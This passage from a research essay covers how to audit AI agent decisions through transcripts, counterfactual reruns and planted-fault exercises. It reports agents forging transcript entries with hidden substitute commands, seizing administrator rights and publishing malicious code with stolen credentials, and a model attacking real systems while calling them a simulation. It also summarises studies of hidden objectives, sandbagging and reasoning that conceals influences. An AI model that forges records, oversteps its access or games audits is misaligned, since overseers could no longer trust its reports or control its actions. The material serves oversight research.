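The faked entries are the most serious problem for anyone who relies on a transcript. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for a hidden command to run instead. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, but the final version of the technique could replace any command with another. The proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assumes that nobody on the agent's side invents entries. That assumption was false here, so even a recorded violation would need confirmation from another source.

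The board's weakness as evidence is one of forensic readiness. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement on 20 July. OpenAI copied the board that day, but by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights on the computers that hosted it, and METR had no transcripts from that period. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, so it seems fair to conclude that they probably did not alter the board.

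### Finding an author without the log

With the broader set of transcripts, METR drew another 100 messages and found the exact action that wrote each of 93. For six more, it identified an agent as the probable or clear author but did not find the action. One message remained unexplained.

Those six required other evidence, such as the name an agent used on the board, the content of the message, and what the agent wrote later. In two cases, a reset had erased the agent's recent activity from its transcript and memory, but the messages remained on the board. The agent later found them and wrote that it did not remember sending them. In another case, an agent had set up a program that posted automatically, and a message appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

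Names are weak evidence of authorship, since the agents chose their own and could presumably have used another's. Some agents began signing messages cryptographically, which would have tied each message to the holder of a key. But by the end of 13 July, keys had been published for only 19 names, all on that day, when the attack was nearly over. Those names account for 429 signed messages, well under 1% of the total. For nearly all the messages that mattered, identifying the author depended on matching the board with the transcripts.

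### When AI models read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages. METR checked parts by hand but writes that it had to defer substantially to the agents.

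METR's analysts made mistakes that it didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a further reason for caution. METR found no case of its analysts lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

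Yun and colleagues could count their readers' unsupported assertions because they had an answer key. METR had no such key, so it can't say how many of its analysts' findings went beyond the evidence. METR could still check particular points, as it did with the sampled messages and with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

### How Anthropic changed its reading

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them some. In its written reasoning, Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that it had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise.

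In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The July conclusion was unsupported even though Anthropic had the complete transcripts, because they established what the model did and wrote but not what it believed.

The new assessment looked for evidence that didn't depend on the model's word. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic showed each tool result the model had received, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised evidence of real systems after only 1% of its actions. It described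 the results as part of a simulation after 72%, and didn't address whether they were real after the rest.

This supports the finding that signs of a real system were available to the model and that it could recognise them. It does not establish that the model knew the truth and hid it, and Anthropic found no evidence of conscious dishonesty. Anthropic describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, based partly on reruns with edited evidence. "Recklessness" fits the recorded actions well, since the model looked for cryptocurrency and a phone number to get its package published. "Biased reasoning" is harder to establish from outside, though the gap between 79% and 1% is difficult to explain without it.

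The number of incidents also changed, from three to four. For the July report, Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no further cases as severe. Anthropic should have limited the July count to the transcripts it had searched, because a claim that there were no other incidents depends on how complete the search was.

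Anthropic also tested whether AI monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. METR's analysts had shown a similar tendency. An investigator using an AI reader could guard against this by giving it only the actions and tool results first, then adding the agent's explanations. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can try this on the same record. It has also agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of all four incidents.

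## Can a decision be rerun with one thing changed?

Anthropic relied partly on reruns with edited evidence because even a complete transcript shows only what came before a decision, not what caused it. For example, if the loan agent read an outdated policy, it might still have refused the loan because of the missed payments, and record B would look the same whichever was the cause.

Counting many transcripts doesn't solve this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a collection of attacks on AI agents. Of 9,199 attacks that led to an unsafe action, 84.9% had reached the agent through replies from online services and the rest through local material such as files. Nearly the same share of the test tasks, 84.6%, had put the attack in service replies, so the first figure isn't evidence that those replies are more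 dangerous. After adjustment for the kind of attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a plausible range from 0.63 to 2.02, so one can't tell from these data whether the route mattered.

The last suspicious action is also a poor guide to where the agent made its decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a message with hidden instructions, decides to give a refund, and then issues it. The refund call does the damage, but the agent has already made the decision by then.

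### Rerunning the refused loan

Counterfactual reconstruction means replaying a decision with one thing changed, to test whether that thing made a difference. For the loan, an auditor with access to the agent would:

1. restore everything as it stood just before the agent opened the policy;
2. let the agent continue with nothing changed, 20 times, and count the refusals;
3. restore the same state, replace the old policy with the later one (threshold 610), and let the agent continue another 20 times;
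4. compare the two counts.

Suppose the agent refuses in 18 of the 20 unchanged reruns and in 3 of 20 under the later policy. The old policy would have raised the refusal rate by 90 − 15 = 75 percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the difference goes from about 46 to 87 points, which is wide because there are so few runs, but well above zero.

The auditor needs the unchanged reruns despite already knowing that the agent refused. If it had refused in only 4 of 20 unchanged reruns, the original refusal would have been largely due to chance, and 3 refusals in 20 under the later policy would be almost no evidence that the policy made a difference.

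An unchanged decision can also mislead. If either the threshold or the missed payments would be enough for a refusal, changing only one still produces a refusal. The auditor has to try both changes together, as with the two agents that could each have approved the fraudulent payment.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reports a well-controlled comparison, although it didn't reconstruct past decisions. Six AI models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Hagar changed only a short note about the user. Across 3,000 runs, naming a publisher the user liked raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the presence of a note alone probably didn't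 cause the increase. The loan auditor could use a similar placebo by replacing the old policy with an identical copy, to check whether the swap itself affects the result.

Hagar's software can also shuffle the order of the runs. If the auditor did all the unchanged reruns on Monday and all the changed ones on Friday, and the vendor updated the model on Wednesday, the update would look like an effect of the policy.

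### What the record must hold

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, sets out six preconditions for replaying an agent's decision under changed conditions. Adapted to the loan, and with random-number state added, the record needs:

- the exact version of the model, and not just its name;
- everything the model had in front of it, including instructions, earlier messages and descriptions of its tools;
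- the settings that control randomness in its output;
- the result of every tool call;
- the policy and permissions in force;
- the contents of any database or file that the agent's tools can read or change;
- the position of every random-number generator involved.

The 40-megabyte record A is better for rerunning a decision than record B because it contains every prompt and tool result, so the auditor can give the model the same text again. Record B identifies the policy but is too small to hold all of that. A lender that wants to be able to rerun decisions has to accept some of the storage expense and privacy risk of a large record, perhaps for a sample of its loans.

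Solozobov also wrote software that checks existing records for a few of these preconditions, but didn't run any replays. The software scored six records, three real and three synthetic, and all of them fell short. None of the real ones identified the exact model version. Nobody had prepared those records for an audit, so the result is weak evidence of what careful companies keep.

Even with all the material, the auditor must decide how the tools should behave in the rerun. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay with frozen data. In a live rerun, the credit agency might return today's score instead of 612. Stored replies prevent this, but only if the agent makes the same requests as before. If it now requests payslips that the original agent never requested, there is no stored reply, so the auditor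 needs a rule for such cases before starting.

A product that offers "replay" may not let an auditor rerun a decision with one thing changed. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents with five replay modes, only two of which rerun anything. The "exact" mode reports whether a run meets certain conditions for exact replay. In the experimental mode for testing changes, a substituted model reply affects the rest of the run, but a substituted tool result changes only the saved output. If the loan agent received the policy through a tool, an auditor who swapped it there would see no effect on the rest of the run and might wrongly conclude that the policy didn't matter.

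### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then usually picks one at random. The operator can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. The operator can also try to repeat the same random picks with a seed, a number that fixes their sequence. With either method, models hosted on a vendor's servers may still give different answers to the same request.

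Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can affect its result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. The loan agent's answer may therefore depend very slightly on how busy the vendor's server was then.

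This usually makes no visible difference. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in models that reason at length before answering. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) compared thousands of answers from OpenAI's service to requests with fixed seeds, and found that differences were rare and clustered at a small number of token positions.

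Anyone who runs a model on their own servers can largely prevent identical reruns from giving different outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes between using a seed to make the random picks repeatable and using calculations that don't depend on batch size to keep the rounding consistent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added such calculations to SGLang, a program for running language models.

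A lender that rents its model doesn't control the server it runs on. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model, none of four comparable pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls produced matching answers. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed, but an auditor would face the same uncertainty about the service.

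The model itself may change or disappear over months. Hagar's software records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the vendor reported, because the same name may not always refer to the same model. When the vendor retires a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it. In a survey for an earlier paper, Solozobov found no product that could still replay decisions after a vendor withdrew a model without notice.

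The auditor can still play back the old run. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores each model reply under a hash of the complete request and returns that reply whenever the same request is repeated. This reproduces the run exactly without calling the model. But if the auditor changes 620 to 610 in the policy text, the request's hash changes and no stored reply matches it. Sending the changed request to a newer model would only show how that model treats the applicant.

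To rerun the decision when an objection arrives eight months later, the lender would therefore need a contract that keeps the old version available, or a model whose files it can store itself. It could also run the likely comparisons soon after the decision, though it would have to guess what the objection would be.

### How closely does a replay match?

Replay fidelity is how closely a replay matches the original run under a stated comparison. The choice of comparison can matter a great deal, as Liu and Lu (2026) found in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps in which agents run errands by writing code. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147, without calling a model.

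One set of replays used the settings reconstructed for the original runs, including a seed set once at the start. A second set also reset the random-number generator before each step. A run counted as a match only if two separate replays both matched.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
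| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the 26-run gap in the first row was harmless. In 25 runs, the first difference in the printed text was in the details of login tokens, the temporary passes that apps issue to a user. When Liu and Lu let the code continue, 24 of those runs ended with the same database and verdict. The remaining run was too slow to finish, which is why no row reaches 71. In four other runs, the stored data differed even though the output and verdict matched.

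Liu and Lu found a difference that even the strictest comparison missed, so the loosest one is not enough either. The run they tested logged in 20 times. Under the declared settings, each login produced a new token, while resetting the generator produced the same token every time. When they logged out and tried to reuse the first token, the app accepted it in one reconstruction and rejected it in the other. Similarly, a replay of the loan could end in the same refusal but behave differently once the auditor changed the policy and let it continue.

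These results come from one old version of AppWorld and one agent, and the replays couldn't show how a live model would react to different text on its screen. They also don't establish that the original software reset its generator before each step.

### Restored copies that agree with one another

An auditor could restore the saved state several times and check whether the copies behave alike. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that this check can pass even when every copy is wrong. They used a test environment in which tool calls fail at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. They saved 24 states partway through runs, restored five copies of each, and compared the copies with the run that had continued without interruption.

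| Chance that a tool call fails | States where all five copies agreed | States where the copies departed from the live run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| 20% | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

The saved states were identical byte for byte, but they didn't include the position of the random-number generator. Each copy therefore started from the beginning of the random sequence, while the live run was already partway through the same sequence. When the researchers also saved and restored that position, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states at both failure rates. Replaying every step from the beginning also worked.

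The final test result was the same in every condition because the script retried failed calls, so a comparison of outcomes alone would have shown perfect fidelity.

They propose that anyone who claims to know why an agent failed should publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a separate, unedited reference run. None of the rerun methods they examined came with one. For the loan, the auditor could first rerun the agent unchanged and compare the result with the recorded continuation, or rebuild the state from the first step. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) suggests that auditors routinely sample decisions, replay them, and report how often the replays match and why some don't. If the record lacks the model version, auditors can't tell ordinary randomness from a changed model.

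### Exact and statistical replay

An exact replay reproduces the original run step by step, including its random picks, and can confirm that the recorded steps lead to the recorded result. If the auditor then changes something in ordinary software, such as a line of code that compares the score with the threshold, one rerun can show how that run would have ended.

Statistical replay requires only that restored runs produce each outcome about as often as the original system would have. It supports claims about rates, such as the 75-point difference in refusals. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, replay from a restored state identifies the average difference between two choices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would require a different certificate here, showing that restored and live runs agree on a named measure within a margin fixed in advance.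 Statistical replay is usually the only kind available with a hosted model.

The applicant, of course, cares about one refusal and not about a rate. The rates still limit what could be true of it. If they are exactly 18 in 20 and 3 in 20, then at most 3 of the 18 refusals under the old policy would have happened under the later one too. At least 15 of the 18, or 83%, depended on the policy. In symbols, with p₀ as the refusal rate under the old policy and p₁ as the rate under the later one, the share is at least

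(p₀ − p₁) / p₀ = (0.90 − 0.15) / 0.90 = 0.83.

By similar reasoning, the probability that the outdated policy caused this refusal is at most (1 − p₁) / p₀, or 94%. An auditor could fairly write that the policy probably caused the refusal, but not that it certainly did. Having only 20 runs in each group adds uncertainty beyond this range.

Replaying the original exactly wouldn't completely remove the problem, because changing the policy text changes the model's next-token probabilities, and the same random numbers may then select unrelated words. Shah says that matching the randomness across runs that diverge this way is hard, and leaves it for later work.

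### Which step made the difference?

If an auditor doesn't know what to change, reruns can help find the decisive step. Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, allows five kinds of change: having the same model redo a step, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, or switching to another model. Redoing a step changes only the random sampling, so it measures how much the outcome depended on chance at that step.

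Rerunning one step also reruns every later step. If the loan agent gets another try at an unimportant early step, it may approve the loan only because it also gets another try at the real decision. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which another try still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, after which the run was committed to its result.

This rule can't divide responsibility between two steps that cause a failure together. Shah's test case is a small simulation that fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the published total implies that each does so 30% of the time when tried again. With both mistakes kept, failure is certain. With one kept, its probability is 0.3, and with neither it is 0.3² = 0.09. Shah averages what each mistake adds on its own and what it adds when the other is already there, a method known as the Shapley value:

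½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

The two shares add up to 0.91, the exact rise in risk from 0.09 to 1. The software estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and at about zero for an irrelevant third step. It also found the decisive step in another three-step simulation. These tests show that the calculations work on tiny systems with known answers. Shah reports no accuracy figures for real agents, and the method does not cover tools with real side effects.

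*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested diagnoses on running agents. The agents were small AI models that handled refunds, recalls and stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. The researchers collected 62 failures that the agents reliably repeated. They gave each failure to 13 models, including two that had produced some of the failures, and asked each model to name a step and one replacement action.

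The software then replayed the run up to that step, checked that every tool result matched the original byte for byte, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, it repeated the procedure with the agent's own action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven of the diagnosing models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded 5 times out of 5, compared with 1 out of 5 with the placebo, for a score of +80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then never succeeded, compared with 3 times out of 5 with the placebo, so this diagnosis scored −60 points.

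The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, averaged +51.3 points and the lowest-scoring +32.3, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The placebo was essential because the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time when Canale and Soulis picked a random step and changed nothing. With a simple count of successes, those would have been attributed to the diagnosis. Always blaming the last step works well on some tests of reading transcripts, but here it cut GPT-6.1 Sol's score from +45.2 to +28.1.

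The same model was much less helpful when it had to step in during the run, without knowing whether the agent would fail. Its effect on the same 62 failures fell to +30.6 points, the lowest of five models tested that way. A model that is good at auditing failures may therefore not be good at monitoring.

A repair can succeed without correcting the original mistake. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can earn a full score. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants the agent to work, but an auditor who has to say what went wrong would do better to test a specific suspicion, as in the loan example. The results also come from one simulated company, and a single model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

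### Deciding again under another policy

Much of this difficulty disappears if ordinary code applied the rule. If a program refuses every score below the threshold, an auditor can tell without rerunning the language model that a score of 612 fails with a threshold of 620 and passes with one of 610.

Solozobov names two companies, Styra and Permit.io, whose products use logs of past permission requests to show how each would have turned out under a modified policy. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that does the same for AI agents. It checks an agent's recorded action against a new policy without repeating the agent's reasoning or carrying out the action. The record must contain everything the check depended on, which for the loan means at least the score, the policy version and any exceptions that applied.

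This kind of replay takes little enough computation to cover every past decision. After discovering the outdated policy, the lender could rerun all its refusals from that week with the threshold set to 610 and list everyone who scored between 610 and 619, including applicants who never complained.

It answers a narrow question, however. *agent-risk* (2026) sets out how far such a replay can go. Let f be the old rule, g the new one, and Iₜ the information the rule used at step t. The first step at which the two rules disagree is

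σ = min{t : g(Iₜ) ≠ f(Iₜ)}.

If the old and new rules never disagree, the new rule would not have changed the recorded run. If the new rule stops the agent where the old one let it continue, the run would have ended there. But if the new rule lets the agent continue where the old one stopped it, the record doesn't show what would have happened next, so the auditor has to make assumptions or run the agent.

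The refused loan falls into that last category. The application passes the threshold under the later policy, but the original run ended at the refusal. The old record therefore can't show whether the agent would then have declined the loan over the missed payments, or whether the employee would have agreed. Reruns can estimate what the agent would have done, but the employee would have to decide again, this time knowing that someone had objected.

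## Can auditors find problems that were planted on purpose?

Reruns help an auditor who already suspects something. In the loan case, nobody suspected an outdated policy until the applicant objected, and no one ever objects to some faulty decisions. Planting problems tests whether auditors can find a fault without being told where it is.

The organisers put known faults into some cases, leave others sound, and seal a list of which is which. They open the list only after the auditors have handed in their findings. For example, the lender could take 40 test applications and have its agent decide ten of them under a withdrawn policy. The reconstruction test also has a sealed answer, but its investigators get their questions in advance, whereas here the auditors have to work out what to ask. The main scores are:

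- the detection rate, which is the share of faulty cases that the auditors flag;
- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases that they flag;
- the identification rate, which is the share of faults that they describe correctly;
- the time they need.

An auditor who flags one of the ten loans because the missed payments look odd has detected a faulty case without identifying the fault.

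Auditors often rate their suspicion on a scale instead of answering yes or no. The detection and false-alarm rates then depend on the cutoff for calling a case flawed, since a lower cutoff catches more faults but raises more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Suppose an auditor rates three flawed loans at 90, 60 and 40, and three sound ones at 70, 30 and 20. The flawed loan has the higher rating in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect auditor scores 1.

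In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues found that human auditors with full transcripts of AI safety research scored 0.59 and fully identified the planted problem in only 17% of cases.

### Rare problems and false alarms

Exercises usually contain a much larger share of faulty cases than auditors would meet in practice, which makes the results look more useful than they are. Suppose that 100 of the lender's 10,000 refusals used an outdated policy, and that an auditor catches 90% of faulty refusals but also wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The auditor then flags 90 faulty refusals and 990 sound ones, so only about 8% of the 1,080 alarms are real.

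In symbols, if π is the share of cases that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If half the refusals had been faulty, 90% of the same auditor's alarms would have been real. When only 1% are faulty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. An exercise can't measure the false-alarm rate unless it includes sound cases.

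### Looking for a hidden objective

In an exercise that Anthropic reported in 2025, researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal, and four teams tried to discover the objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, a 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The exercise also didn't include a model without a hidden objective for comparison, so it couldn't show how often a team would have reported an objective that didn't exist.

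Repeating such an exercise is difficult because people who have heard the answer can't take part again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replacing the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh on every run. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools to inspect its internal workings. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and often stuck to an early theory. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

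Combining runs may have helped less than it could have. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, four independent runs include at least one success 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43% of the time. With many more runs, the right answer should nearly always appear among the findings, but something still has to pick it out. The 42% may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the same exercise to develop it.

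Anthropic found that searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were key to finding the planted problem. Most outside auditors can do neither, so they would probably have done worse even with the same skills.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model; more capable models have since been released. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

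| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a piece of raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| First words of the answer, with the helper | 51.6% |
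| Summaries and transcripts of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

These figures also depend heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Ten guesses are also generous, since an auditor examining the refused loan could list nearly every likely fault in that many.

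### Was the evidence missing, or did the auditor miss it?

A low detection rate isn't enough to tell whether the record or the auditor was at fault. Giving the same auditor different evidence can help distinguish these causes, and AuditBench has examples of both.

One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user mentioned specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when it had a tool that displayed concepts active inside the model, which pointed the agent towards AI policy. The agent was the same, so its earlier failures were largely due to missing evidence.

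Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries of earlier test conversations described this directly, but agents that read them mistook it for sycophancy. The results for raw text also suggest that the problem was the auditor, not a lack of evidence. Agents were allowed to use that technique with or without the helper, but in two thirds of the runs without the helper, they never tried it.

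Extra evidence can make an auditor worse at finding some problems. Agents with the summaries identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but they identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. They also questioned the model about a third as often, and often used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. The auditor of record A could similarly waste time on whatever stood out most in its 40 megabytes.

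*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) varied a human team's access to the models it audited. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, which might make a dangerous AI system look harmless. At the UK AI Security Institute, a team of three or four auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. In the first phase, the team could read transcripts, question the models and examine their internals. After 160 person-hours, it had caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging.

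The team then got another 80 person-hours with the same models and permission to train them, without being told how it had done in the first phase. It found the sandbagging model it had missed because that model's test score jumped after training on a single worked example, evidence the team could not get in the first phase. But sound models sometimes improved after such training too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

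The second phase also gave the team more time and a second look, so the improvement isn't due to access alone. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate reliable rates from one team and so few models. Still, the false alarms are a reason for caution in applying AuditBench's success rates to models that might have nothing wrong with them.

### Finding the flaw among many reports

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, ran a larger exercise that included models with no planted flaw. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict whether patients would die or lose their independence. They then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. The copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6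 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could submit any patient data and see the prediction, but nothing else.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), and the median run took 16 minutes. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so Astra found the flaw in 23 of the 24 flawed models. The model it missed had the smallest of the reversed effects.

Astra also reported a problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, a false-alarm rate of 88% if any reported problem counts as an alarm. It listed an average of 17.3 problems for these models and 10.0 for the flawed ones, so a regulator who judged models by the number of reported problems would have suspected the wrong ones.

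Liu and Yang checked 1,089 reported problems against the models, using a rule they had fixed in advance, and 60% failed. Most of the failures described something real but smaller than the rule required, such as a slight jump in risk. About 15% of the checked reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model at all. The order of the reports was more helpful than their number, because Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. However, the order can't show whether a model has a flaw, because some problem is also listed first when the model is sound.

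A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws, and none of its reports failed the check. Similarly, a simple program by Yun and colleagues answered lookup questions perfectly while language models guessed. The script had a large advantage because Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw to expect and built it around the same measures as the check. Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well Astra would find one that nobody had anticipated.

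More access made little difference here. Liu and Yang gave Astra the complete internals of two of the sound models and measured how closely it could describe what they computed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.951 with the internals and 0.947 without. The result probably differs from that of Anthropic's exercise because of the size of the systems. An auditor can learn most of the behaviour of a model with 25 inputs by querying it enough times, but nobody can test a language model on every possible input.

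### Does the recorded reasoning disclose an influence?

Organisers can also plant an influence on a single answer and check whether the record mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and its written reasoning should mention the hint. The lender could note in a loan file that the branch manager expects a refusal, then check whether the agent's stated reasons include the note.

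*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Young also cites an earlier study that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025.

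Models also acknowledged some kinds of hints more often than others. The rate was 53.9% for a supposed expert's opinion and 35.5% for appeals to consistency. A lender that tested its agent with one kind of planted remark would learn little about how often it acknowledges other kinds.

The score depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three scoring methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On the hints that cited an expert, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A figure such as 89.9% is therefore hard to compare with results from another study. The 41,832 runs also amount to only seven per model and question, enough for one run without a hint and one with each kind of hint. Hosted models can answer identical requests differently, so a few of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

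Where a model acknowledges a hint affects which records a lender should keep. Many models write out their reasoning before writing a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In more than half, an auditor who read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence. In 11.8%, neither text acknowledged the hint, so even a lender that kept every word would have had no sign of it.

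In *Lie to Me*, Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it in their answers. The data show only that models mention the hint more often in their reasoning than in their answers, which could also happen because answers are shorter.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores a model's written reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The paper keeps both separate from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used. If a loan agent refused an application because of the manager's remark but wrote a clear and complete argument based on missed payments, that argument would still score well on legibility and coverage.

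*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) asks how much better a reader does with the reasoning than without it. If α is the share of cases in which the best possible reader correctly judges some fact about the answer, the gain is

δ = α(with reasoning) − α(prompt only).

Suppose the fact is whether the manager's remark influenced the refusal. If a reader who sees only the loan file and the remark is right 80% of the time, and a reader who also sees the reasoning is right 85% of the time, then δ is 5 percentage points. Reporting only the 85% would credit the reasoning with what the reader could already tell from the prompt. Real readers may gain less than the formula implies, since it assumes a reader who makes perfect use of the text.

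Some evidence suggests that more open reasoning makes a planted problem easier to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared two versions of a model with the same hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The first version, trained and released by other researchers, answered only yes or no and gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Audits of this version were less successful than audits of the second, which Wang, Bau and Wallace had retrained. The first version was also worse at ordinary conversation, so the missing reasons may not explain the whole difference.

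According to their paper, planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which is a problem for planted-problem exercises generally. In the released set of models that included the yes-or-no version, training had cut a score for natural-looking reasoning to 46.7% of the original model's score. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained those models more gently, and one auditing tool's success at recovering the hidden rule tended to improve most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. An exercise with damaged models may therefore underrate a tool that would work on ordinary ones.

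### Corrupting the record to test the audit tools

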